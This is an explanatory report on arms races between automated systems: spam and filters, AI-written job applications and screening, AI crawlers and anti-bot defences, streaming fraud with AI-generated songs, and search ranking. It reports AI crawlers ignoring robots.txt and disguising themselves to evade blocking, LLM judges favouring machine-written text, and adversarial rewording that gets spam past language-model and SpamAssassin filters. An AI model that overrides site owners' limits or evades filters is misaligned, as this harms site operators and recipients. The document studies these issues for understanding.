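To measure what spam earned, researchers ran eight copies of the Storm botnet's software on their own equipment. These copies joined the botnet as relays, passing orders from the central servers to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers changed the links in messages that Storm was already sending to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days in 2008, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million of these messages for an online pharmacy. The messages brought 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total, which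 the copied site stopped at the checkout.

That is about one sale per 12.4 million messages, or $7.86 in revenue per million. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million, about ten times that revenue. Because Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners also ran the pharmacy campaign and paid for little beyond a few programmers. They estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam would bring in about $3.5 million a year, but warned that this estimate rested on a very small sample.

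The supply of people to write to was also limited. The 347.6 million messages were aimed at only 213.8 million different addresses.

### Growing effort and growing harm

Spam's share of all email is a poor test of runaway growth, because it can never pass 100%. When the share rises from 80% to 90%, the number of spam messages for each legitimate one more than doubles, from four to nine. The share can also fall while the amount of spam rises, if legitimate mail grows faster.

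Total volume is a better measure of senders' effort. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day, but one estimate isn't enough to tell whether the volume was still rising. In their view, years of moves and countermoves had changed how spammers worked without changing the size of the problem much.

The amount of spam that reaches inboxes is a better guide to harm than the amount sent. Receiving mail servers accepted about 24% of Storm's pharmacy spam, but most of that never reached an inbox at the large providers. In the researchers' test accounts, about 68 messages per million reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' department let through about 1,310 per million. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection. These figures come from one campaign, so they don't show how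 the providers compare in general.

Even spam that nobody reads costs money to stop. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes a "multi-billion dollar anti-spam industry". That is far more than Storm's pharmacy spam brought in, but the industry also had to deal with every other sender.

Filters also do harm when they block legitimate mail. In the mailing-list test, when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message rose from 10 to 1,000, the ordinary filter blocked one fewer of them but let through 71 more spam messages. The harm from losing legitimate mail therefore limits how far a filter can be tightened, just as the cost of sending limits the spammer.

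### Language models on both sides

By April 2025, language models were writing about 51% of spam, according to a study covered in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda trained a detector using spam from before ChatGPT, almost certainly all written by people, and applied it to malicious emails sent between early 2022 and April 2025. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim works with.

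These figures measure how spam is written, not how much is sent or how much gets through. Barracuda had already detected every message in the sample, so the study can't show whether machine-written spam evades filters more often. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing, not to change their strategy.

Some senders seem to be using language models to adapt to filters. Barracuda says in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that attackers appear to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks. If software ran these tests unattended, the sender's half of the loop would be automatic. But Barracuda inferred this testing from the emails, some of which looked like reworded copies of each other, and did not observe the attackers' software.

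In one experiment, rewording by a language model got up to 73.7% of spam past SpamAssassin, a free filter, at a cost of 0.17 cents per message. That is $1,700 per million messages, more than 200 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned for the same number. A sender with such low returns would have to reuse each version many times to cover the cost.

Senders can justify spending more on a message if it is more persuasive. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested phishing emails, which trick people into giving up information or access, on 7,700 participants. Emails that a language model had tailored to each person, using information from web searches, drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. If each click is worth the same, a sender can afford to pay almost three times as much per tailored email. The extra clicks could also increase harm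 even if the volume of spam did not grow.

Language models can also filter mail. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) trained two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, to recognise spam. In tests on email from the energy company Enron, they missed about 1% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% to 1.5% of legitimate mail. At the higher rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would have about five a week flagged. When the researchers added carefully chosen words to the spam, the models in the worst case caught none of it, much like the ordinary filter in 2004.

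Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, built a set of 23,100 spam, phishing and legitimate emails and used it to test two newer models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, as filters. They tested both models with the text alone and with added details such as the sender, links and attachments. The paper also cites work by Pajola and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of filters trained on older mail fell by up to 40 percentage points on mail written by language models. The legitimate messages in that test were also machine-written, so some of the drop may have come from unfamiliar legitimate mail.

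Such tests don't retrain the filter and then let the sender respond, so they cover half a round of the contest. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows that more senders are using language models and that researchers are testing them as filters, but not that each trend is driving the other.

### Job applications

Employers face a similar problem when applicants use language models to write applications. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen 45% in a year, and many observers attribute much of the increase to these tools.

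Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term jobs, introduced a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs between January and September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. They measured how well each letter was tailored to a job by how closely its keywords matched the advertisement.

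Using the tool raised this score by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large effect. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. Before the launch, a well-tailored letter made an employer more likely to contact the applicant. Afterwards that link weakened by 52%, even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which applicants had used it.

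Employers put more weight on workers' reputation scores instead, which may make it harder for newcomers to get hired. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring, though they call this result preliminary.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same marketplace to estimate who loses when letters stop being informative. Before language models, tailoring a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. They then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. These estimates describe an extreme case, since letters still carried some information in the market Cui and colleagues observed.

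Both studies show that employers lost a useful signal, and Cui and colleagues also show that employers turned to another. Neither shows a feedback loop between applicants' software and employers' software. Applicants still chose when to use the tool, although most submitted its letters with little or no editing, and employers still chose whom to hire.

Automated screening could supply the missing half of the loop. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) says employers now routinely use language models to screen and rank applicants. It uses 2,245 résumés written by people to test whether the models prefer résumés they wrote. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. This gives applicants a reason to switch to whichever model the screener favours. To show a closed loop, researchers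 would also need evidence that applicants switch and that employers change their screening in response.

The number of applications could grow even without such a preference. Suppose every applicant wants five interviews, but employers offer only four per applicant. If everyone sends 50 applications and gets four interviews, each would need to send about 63 to get five at the same success rate. But when everyone sends 63, the success rate falls because employers still offer only four interviews per applicant, and the next target is about 79. Each round multiplies the number of applications by about 1.25, which is the loop gain. The effort of writing applications once held the numbers down, but it has almost disappeared.

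Freelancer.com limits this loop by capping applications. In 2023 it allowed free members six a month, Basic members 50 and Plus members 100. Its data therefore can't show how far applications would rise on a site without a cap.

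## What happens when AI crawlers and anti-bot defences adapt to each other?

Freelancer.com can cap job applications because every applicant has an account. Most websites show their pages to anyone, so they cannot as easily limit how much a program reads.

A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, collects the links on it, and does the same with the linked pages. Search engines have relied on crawlers since the 1990s. AI companies now also use them to collect text for training language models and to fetch pages live so that chatbots can answer questions about recent events or current prices.

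Live fetching grows with the number of questions people ask, because a chatbot may download the same page again for each person who asks about it. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, found that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025 while live fetches rose by about 33%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists about 11,100 requests a day from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, compared with 790 from GPTBot, which collects training data for the same company.

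### Asking crawlers to stay away

Site owners can post rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. The file can list the parts of a site that a named crawler may visit and set a minimum wait between requests. It can't enforce these rules, so a crawler's developer decides whether to obey them, and a crawler can also give a false name.

Many website owners have tightened their rules for AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, cites a study of text collections used to train AI. In April 2023, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text from the most actively maintained sites, but by April 2024 they covered more than a quarter. By September 2026, nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, according to *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* by Zyte,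 a company that sells scraping tools.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy site run by their institution, Duke University. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first allowed nearly everything. The second added a 30-second wait between requests, the third limited most crawlers to one section of the site, and the fourth banned most crawlers from every page. The last two exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's.

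The table shows how well six AI crawlers complied with three rules. Compliance with the wait is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and compliance with the other two rules is the share of requests that went to permitted pages.

| Crawler | Company | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
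| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Across all kinds of crawler, average compliance fell from 62% for the 30-second wait to 31% for the single-section rule and 26% for the full ban. The first figure overstates deliberate compliance, because a crawler that rarely visits leaves long gaps anyway, and many met the 30-second rule before the site introduced it. Crawlers can also take a long time to pick up new rules. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week.

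Other evidence is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews one study that found moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI bots and another that found the major ones generally obeyed it. TollBit reports that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt. For ChatGPT-User the figure was 42%, although earlier in the year, on different sites, that crawler had obeyed Duke's full ban completely. Search Engine Journal now warns that fetches triggered by a user may bypass robots.txt. One argument for allowing this is that the user could have opened the same page in a browser.

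### What the crawling costs

Bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, explains why bots cost more to serve than people. People mostly read popular pages, which a nearby cache can usually supply. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

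Bots make up 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's request would be about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. The comparison is rough because the second figure also covers bots that use other routes into the system. According to the Foundation's April 2025 statement, reprinted in The Signpost (2025), the higher everyday load also leaves less room for surges of readers during major events.

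Small sites have less capacity to spare. At the Pratt Institute in New York, disguised bots sent nearly a million requests a day, or about 11 a second, to one research lab's database. In a 2025 account cited by Kim and colleagues, the programmer Xe Iaso described an Amazon crawler that destabilised a code-hosting server.

Language-model agents can add to the load. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it links to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The Foundation said these agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its query services in May.

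Figures for the wider web come mostly from companies that sell defences, and they count different things:

- TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last months of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.
- 51Degrees put AI bots at 13% of web sessions in May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to Press Gazette's *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits*. Its count includes the crawler for Microsoft's Bing search engine.
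- AI crawlers made just under 1% of the requests on Cloudflare's network in early 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025).

Cloudflare's chief executive said in June 2026 that bots of all kinds had overtaken people. The figures from TollBit and 51Degrees both point to rapid growth, but they cannot be combined into one trend because the two companies count different things.

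### Limits, blocks and disguises

A site that can't rely on crawlers to honour its requests can slow visitors down. Suppose it allows each network address 60 pages a minute. A crawler using one address would need more than 11 days to collect a million pages. With 1,000 addresses, it would need about 17 minutes without any address exceeding the limit.

Sites can also block crawlers by name or address. Blocking by name mainly catches crawlers that identify themselves honestly. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that bots change addresses easily, so blocking addresses is not enough on its own. Some services therefore score each visitor on how much its software and behaviour resemble a bot's.

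Disguised bots also make it harder to count human readers. Around May 2025, Wikipedia saw an unusual rise in traffic that appeared human, mostly from Brazil. The Wikimedia Foundation updated its bot detection and found that much of the May and June increase came from bots built to evade detection. After this correction, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Foundation's *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (first published in October 2025). The Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirmed that human readership was falling but said that changes in bot detection made the exact decline hard to determine.

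By March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, according to its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). Most sites seem to do much less. DataDome, which sells bot defences, tested 21,491 popular sites with ten bots, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

### A puzzle for every visitor

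Anubis, a free program that protects sites including the Linux kernel's online archives, makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before showing the site. The idea comes from an old proposal to make spammers' computers do some work for each email they send. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that such puzzles take a lot of computation to solve but little to check.

The site sends the browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the end and puts the result through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into an unpredictable 64-digit code. The browser tries one number after another until the code begins with four zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16⁴ (65,536) tries on average.

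According to a notice that Anubis shows visitors, quoted in FeedBagel's *Website Implements Anubis Proof-of-Work System to Block AI Scraping*, the extra work of solving its puzzle is "ignorable" for one person but adds up for a mass scraper. If each puzzle took one second, a crawler that had to solve one for each of ten million pages would need about 116 days of computing.

Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated that the real burden is far lower. A free cloud machine could make about two million tries a second, enough to solve a puzzle in 0.03 seconds. Under the default settings, one solution also gives access to a site for a week, so a crawler can take many pages after solving one puzzle. Ormandy assumed that each of the 11,508 people who had starred Anubis on the code-sharing site GitHub represented a protected site. On that assumption, the free machine could solve a puzzle for every protected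 site in about six minutes.

Requiring more zeros makes the puzzle harder for everyone. The table is based on Ormandy's measured speed and the assumption that a reader's old phone is a tenth as fast.

| Zeros required | Average tries | Cloud machine | Old phone | A million puzzles on the cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 9 hours |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 6 days |
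| 6 | 17 million | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 93 days |

A company with 1,000 such machines could finish the 93 days of work in just over two hours, while the phone's owner would still wait 80 seconds. Ormandy lost access to the kernel archives because he wasn't using a desktop browser, and he found many complaints from people with limited devices.

The puzzle may still stop simple crawlers that can't run it. Anubis's documentation recommends using it alongside stronger methods, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*.

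### Decoy pages

Cloudflare says that blocking a crawler can alert its operator, who then changes tactics. In March 2025 it launched AI Labyrinth, which feeds crawlers useless pages instead. On sites that switch it on, the process runs automatically:

1. Cloudflare's software detects a crawler that seems to be ignoring the site's rules.
2. It adds links to the page that people can't see. They lead to AI-generated pages of scientific facts unrelated to the site.
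3. The crawler follows the links and finds more links to decoys.

When an anti-bot defence automatically serves decoy pages, a crawler that follows their links makes more requests. For example, if each decoy linked to five new ones and the crawler followed every link, one decoy would lead to 780 extra requests over four levels. These numbers are invented because Cloudflare's announcement doesn't give the number of extra requests the decoys attract.

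Several things limit this loop. Developers can cap how many pages a crawler takes from one site, and Cloudflare writes the decoys in advance, so the supply is finite at any moment. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, a help page updated in August 2026, says the hidden links also carry a tag that tells crawlers not to follow them. Kim and colleagues mention a more extreme defence, the "tarpit", which generates fake pages without end. A crawler with no page limit could stay in a tarpit until somebody stopped it.

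Visits to the decoys also give Cloudflare data for improving its detection software, so it can catch more crawlers and send them to decoys. Cloudflare calls this a "beneficial feedback loop", though it has a commercial interest in the product.

### Paying and logging in

Sites can also give crawlers a reason to identify themselves. In March 2026, about a third of requests to Wikimedia's APIs, which let programs request data directly, came from unidentified users, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits*. The Wikimedia Foundation began to set low limits for these users and planned higher limits for those who identify themselves. Bots with community approval are exempt. The Foundation directs companies that need large volumes of data to a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise.

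Wikimedia also offers bulk downloads, which led the programmer Simon Willison (2025) to write that there was "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia. That argument is stronger for training than for live search, which needs current pages.

Payment hasn't yet reduced crawling overall. Digiday concludes from industry data that AI companies are taking more content from publishers despite licensing deals and blocks. Publishers also still have to detect a crawler before they can charge for its access.

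### Who loses when sites close

Site owners worry about losing visitors as well as server bills. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. *terms.txt* notes that Pew doesn't claim the summaries caused the difference.

According to Zyte, AI companies reply that they index the public web as search engines always have. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a broader case for open access in a June 2026 Techdirt article, noting that crawlers help the Internet Archive preserve old pages, researchers investigate discrimination and shoppers compare prices. Noble accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, but fears that the response will block these other uses.

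Anti-bot defences can also shut out new search engines. Duke's strictest file exempted eight established crawlers and banned all others, so a new search engine that obeyed the rules couldn't have indexed the site. Some site owners may go further and take their content off the internet altogether, which *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) calls the "draconian" solution.

The law doesn't settle who is right. Robots.txt isn't legally binding in itself, though one legal analysis argues that ignoring it may have legal consequences. In 2022 a US appeals court held, in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the federal anti-hacking law. That ruling left copyright and contract claims open, and several companies have since sued over the use of their content to train AI, according to Infostart's *Bottal ütik az emberek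 nyomát* (2026). Noble accuses some companies of trying to write their business models into the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022.

### A slow contest with fast parts

Crawlers and anti-bot defences mostly adapt at the pace of software development, because people write both the disguises and the detectors. Both scraping and blocking increased in 2025. TollBit recorded a 29% increase in AI scraping from the second quarter to the third and another 20% by the fourth. The number of sites trying to block AI bots rose by 336% in a year, according to TollBit figures reported by Infostart.

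These figures are consistent with an arms race, but they don't show that either increase caused the other. Crawling would probably have grown even without defences, because more people were using AI search. Costs limit crawling, as they limit spam, but an AI company can spread the cost of crawling a page over many paying users.

The responses that happen at machine speed mostly reduce traffic. A rate limit refuses excess requests at once, and a crawler that follows the rules leaves when it reads a ban. A blocked crawler could retry and add load, as in other retry loops, but none of these studies measured this. Duke's test site received 113,601 visits under the loosest rules and 113,060 under the full ban, so the ban caused no visible surge, although the loss of some crawlers could have masked extra visits from others.

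Decoys are the exception because they work by attracting more requests. Cloudflare could measure how many more by comparing the same crawlers' traffic on similar sites with and without AI Labyrinth.

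## What happens when machine-made content is tuned to ranking systems?

Unlike website owners who block crawlers, producers of machine-made songs and articles usually want more attention from other people's software. Their audience depends largely on ranking systems, the programs that choose and order what people see.

A content generator and a ranking system can form a loop:

1. The generator produces several versions of a song, headline or web page.
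2. The ranking system shows each version to some people and promotes those that score well on a measure such as clicks or plays.
3. The producer keeps the winners and has the generator make new versions of them.
4. The ranking system learns from people's responses, so features of past winners count for more in the next round.

Even if both programs run unattended, people are still part of this loop as viewers unless bots supply the clicks or plays. In many real cases, a person also carries out step 3.

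### Selecting for clicks

Suppose a page's clicks per 100 showings equal its usefulness score plus its headline's appeal score, and both scores start at 5. In each round, the generator tests two new versions. A more thorough version adds 1 to usefulness. A more sensational version adds 3 to headline appeal but takes 1 off usefulness. In the first round, the sensational version gets 12 clicks and the thorough one gets 11, so the ranking system promotes the sensational one.

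| Round | Clicks per 100 showings | Usefulness | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 18 | 1 | 17 |

Clicks rise by 80% while usefulness falls by 80%. Choosing the thorough version every time would also have raised clicks, to 14, with usefulness at 9, but it is never chosen because it gets one fewer click in each round.

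Chance can raise the measured score too. If 20 headlines all have a true click rate of 5% and each gets 1,000 showings, the highest measured rate will typically be about 6.3%. A producer who keeps that headline will think it is a quarter better than the others, but its rate will probably fall back to about 5% over the next 1,000 showings.

### Songs played by bots

In the best-documented case, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, in 2024 with using bots to collect royalties on songs that almost nobody was listening to. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), describes a scheme that ran from 2017 to 2024. Smith later pleaded guilty to one of the three counts, so some details in the indictment remain allegations.

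Smith opened thousands of streaming accounts under false names and used rented cloud computers to play his own songs continuously through those accounts. In an email to himself in October 2017, he counted 1,040 bot accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

By those figures, one account earned about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. This was possible because streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool, in proportion to their share of plays. Suppose the pool holds $1,000 and real listeners play 200,000 songs, so each play earns half a cent. If bots add 50,000 plays, each play earns 0.4 cents, and the bots' owner takes $200 that would have gone to other musicians.

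Smith's main problem was a shortage of songs, because the services looked for suspicious bursts of plays. In 2019 he wrote to an associate, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down". From 2018 the chief executive of an AI music company supplied him with machine-made songs, eventually hundreds of thousands. Their contract provided for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, in return for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater.

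In 2024 Smith claimed more than 4 billion plays since 2019. Spread over 200,000 songs, that would be about 11 plays per song per day. Fraud is harder to detect when each song has few plays, so fraud detection gave him a reason to upload more songs, much as better email filters gave spammers a reason to send more messages.

According to the indictment, Smith also put $1.3 million of the royalties back into the scheme between 2020 and 2023, through debit cards that paid for bot accounts. That is about an eighth of the more than $10 million he allegedly took, so a lack of money probably didn't limit the scheme's growth. Opening accounts took a lot of work, and Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to do it. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

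The bots and the royalty payments were both automated, but the loop between them ran through Smith, who read the warnings, ordered more songs and decided how to spend the royalties. His software played the songs whether or not the services paid. It let him run a much larger fraud than one person could have managed by hand.

In April 2023 the bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music's family plans, according to NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat*. Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million plays on those plans that month. Smith would have needed about 4,200 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, to reach his total.

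In March 2018 a distributor warned Smith about suspicious plays. In the spring of 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that pays songwriters their US streaming royalties, stopped his payments. On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* reports that prosecutors had asked for 46 months. Smith must also forfeit $8,091,843.64.

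### Many uploads, few listeners

Machine-made songs have become much easier to produce since Smith started. Deezer, a French streaming service, has run software to detect them since the beginning of 2025. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day that January, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that the number reached 75,000 in April 2026 and nearly 90,000 in June. On peak days, these tracks made up more than half of all new uploads to Deezer.

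Deezer still put the number at nearly 90,000 in its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), so the rise may have slowed. It also said that AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

About 8% of all plays on Deezer are fraudulent, according to Belfiore. If AI tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, those fake plays make up 1.7% of all plays, or roughly a fifth of the fraud. The rest would go to music made by people. Bots can inflate the play count of any song, and AI mainly gives bot owners more songs to spread the plays across.

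Deezer withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent. It also keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. This breaks the loop at step 2, because an AI track gets no promotion for sounding like past hits. The small share of plays therefore doesn't show how AI tracks would do if Deezer's system could recommend them like any other music.

Some people do listen to AI-generated music. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Many may not have known the tracks were AI-generated, since 97% of people in a survey the company commissioned in 2025 failed to tell two AI songs from a human one.

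The 57% figure depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, it would find at least one "AI" track in 63% of libraries of 1,000 human-made songs. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers.

In July Deezer said it would remove AI tracks that people had used for fraud and any that nobody had played for six months. The second rule should clear out a lot of unused music, but it also gives uploaders a reason to have a bot play every track occasionally.

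### Mass-produced web pages

Publishers can use the same approach on search engines. Jake Ward, a search marketer, said on the social network X in November 2023 that his team had taken a competitor's list of web pages, turned the addresses into article titles and used AI to write 1,800 articles. He claimed that this had taken 3.6 million visits from the competitor.

This is step 3 of the loop with a shortcut, since the team copied content that had already succeeded for a competitor instead of testing its own versions. People chose the competitor and decided to publish, so the software sped up a human strategy. Google's ranking was automated but partly based on human behaviour. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in a US antitrust trial in 2023 that a system called Navboost uses records of past clicks to help rank results.

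In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. An older rule focused on automatically generated text, but the new one applies whether people, software or both write the pages. Google can rank violating sites lower or remove them from results.

The policy allows AI-written pages that are useful. This avoids punishing publishers for using AI, but makes the rule harder to enforce automatically. A program can count a site's new pages far more easily than it can judge why someone published them. For example, a shop with 50,000 products may have a good reason to publish 50,000 similar pages.

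Google said in April 2024 that its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This is Google's own measure, and it doesn't show whether publishers were producing fewer such pages.

### Websites built for advertising money

Some websites, known in the industry as "made for advertising" sites, exist mainly to collect money from automated ad buying. A typical one pays little to attract visitors through ads or links on other sites, then shows them pages crowded with ads. Language models can write those pages at very little cost.

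Suppose a site pays 3 cents for each visitor and shows each one 15 ads, for which advertisers pay $3 per thousand. It takes in 4.5 cents per visitor. If the owner spends all of that on more visitors, the loop gain is 1.5. If the price of ads falls below $2 per thousand, the gain drops below 1 and the site shrinks.

One program can buy visitors for a site while advertisers' autobidders buy space on the page. But the visitors are often real people, and the owner can stop reinvesting at any time. There are no public figures on how many of these sites run unattended.

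The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, measures the share of its participants' automated ad spending that goes to such sites. The median was about 15% in 2023, 2.3% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the second, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. ANA (2025) reported a record low of 0.39% in the third quarter.

This is good evidence that advertisers can cut off the money. But the decline wasn't uniform, and in the second quarter of 2025 some advertisers still spent up to 28.7% of their budgets on these sites. Also, the figures come from advertisers in a programme that tracks their spending, and others may be less careful.

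ANA (2026) uses a broader measure. In the second quarter of 2026, only 45.1% of ad spending paid for ads that were measurable, visible, free of fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites. Another 27.2% went to fees, and 10.1% went to ads that people couldn't see.

The same data show why a low price can mislead an ad buyer. Advertisers with worse results paid $6.55 per thousand ads, while those with better results paid $7.90. But per thousand ads that met the ANA's standards, the first group paid $13.80 and the second $11.94. An autobidder set only to find cheap ads would have bought the same kind of ads as the first group.

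### When the ranker is a language model

Search engines and chatbots increasingly use language models to choose which pages to show or cite. If these models prefer machine-written text, a publisher could gain by having a model rewrite its pages, even if the rewriting makes them no more useful to people. Language models that screen job applications have already shown a similar preference.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether search programs favor machine-written text. They had language models rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning, then put both versions in one collection. Search programs based on neural networks tended to rank the machine-written version higher. Older programs that match keywords did not show this preference, which suggests the cause lies in how neural search programs represent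 text.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the machine-written version more often than human judges did. The comparison with people matters because if the machine-written descriptions were simply clearer, people should prefer them too. But there were few human judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

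Not every test has found this bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, by Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), examined language models that grade search results. The graders were too generous to rankers based on language models, but a preliminary test found no evidence that they were biased for or against machine-written text itself. A preference for machine-written text may therefore depend on the model and the task.

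Publishers can also tune pages to be cited in AI answers. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of rewriting pages on 10,000 queries. It measured a page's visibility by how much of the answer drew on the page and how early the answer cited it. The best methods, which included adding quotations, statistics and references, raised visibility by up to 40%. Repeating keywords, a traditional search-engine tactic, helped little.

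A reference or a statistic can make a page more useful, so these gains don't necessarily harm readers. But a rewriting program could just as easily add a made-up statistic, and no one could tell from the visibility score that it was fake unless the answering system checked it.

These experiments test single rounds, so publishers don't keep rewriting their pages while the ranker learns from the results. The experiments show an incentive that could drive a loop, but they don't show a loop occurring. Someone still has to decide to rewrite the pages, unless a publisher gives that job to a language-model agent that tracks citations and edits the site on its own.

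Visibility in one answer is also limited. In the same study, adding references raised the visibility of pages ranked fifth in ordinary search by about 115%, while the top-ranked pages lost about 30% on average. If five pages each supply a fifth of an answer and all improve equally, each still supplies a fifth. Their owners will have paid for the rewriting, and any owner who stops may fall behind.

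## What goes wrong when driverless taxis react to each other?

A bad interaction between driverless taxis can wake residents or block an ambulance. News reports tend to mix three kinds of incident: cars triggering each other, cars obstructing each other, and cars failing separately for the same reason.

### The honking parking lot

In the summer of 2024, car horns repeatedly woke people living near Second and Harrison Streets in San Francisco. The noise came from a parking lot where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, sent its cars to charge between rides. The honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Sophia Tung, who lived next door and set up a live video stream of the lot, told The Verge that the lot usually filled up at about 4 am and that the honking could last an hour.

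Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reports that Waymo had added a horn feature that January to prevent low-speed collisions. A car honked when another vehicle reversed too close to it. This makes sense on a street, where a driver backing out of a parking space may not have looked and will brake at the sound of a horn.

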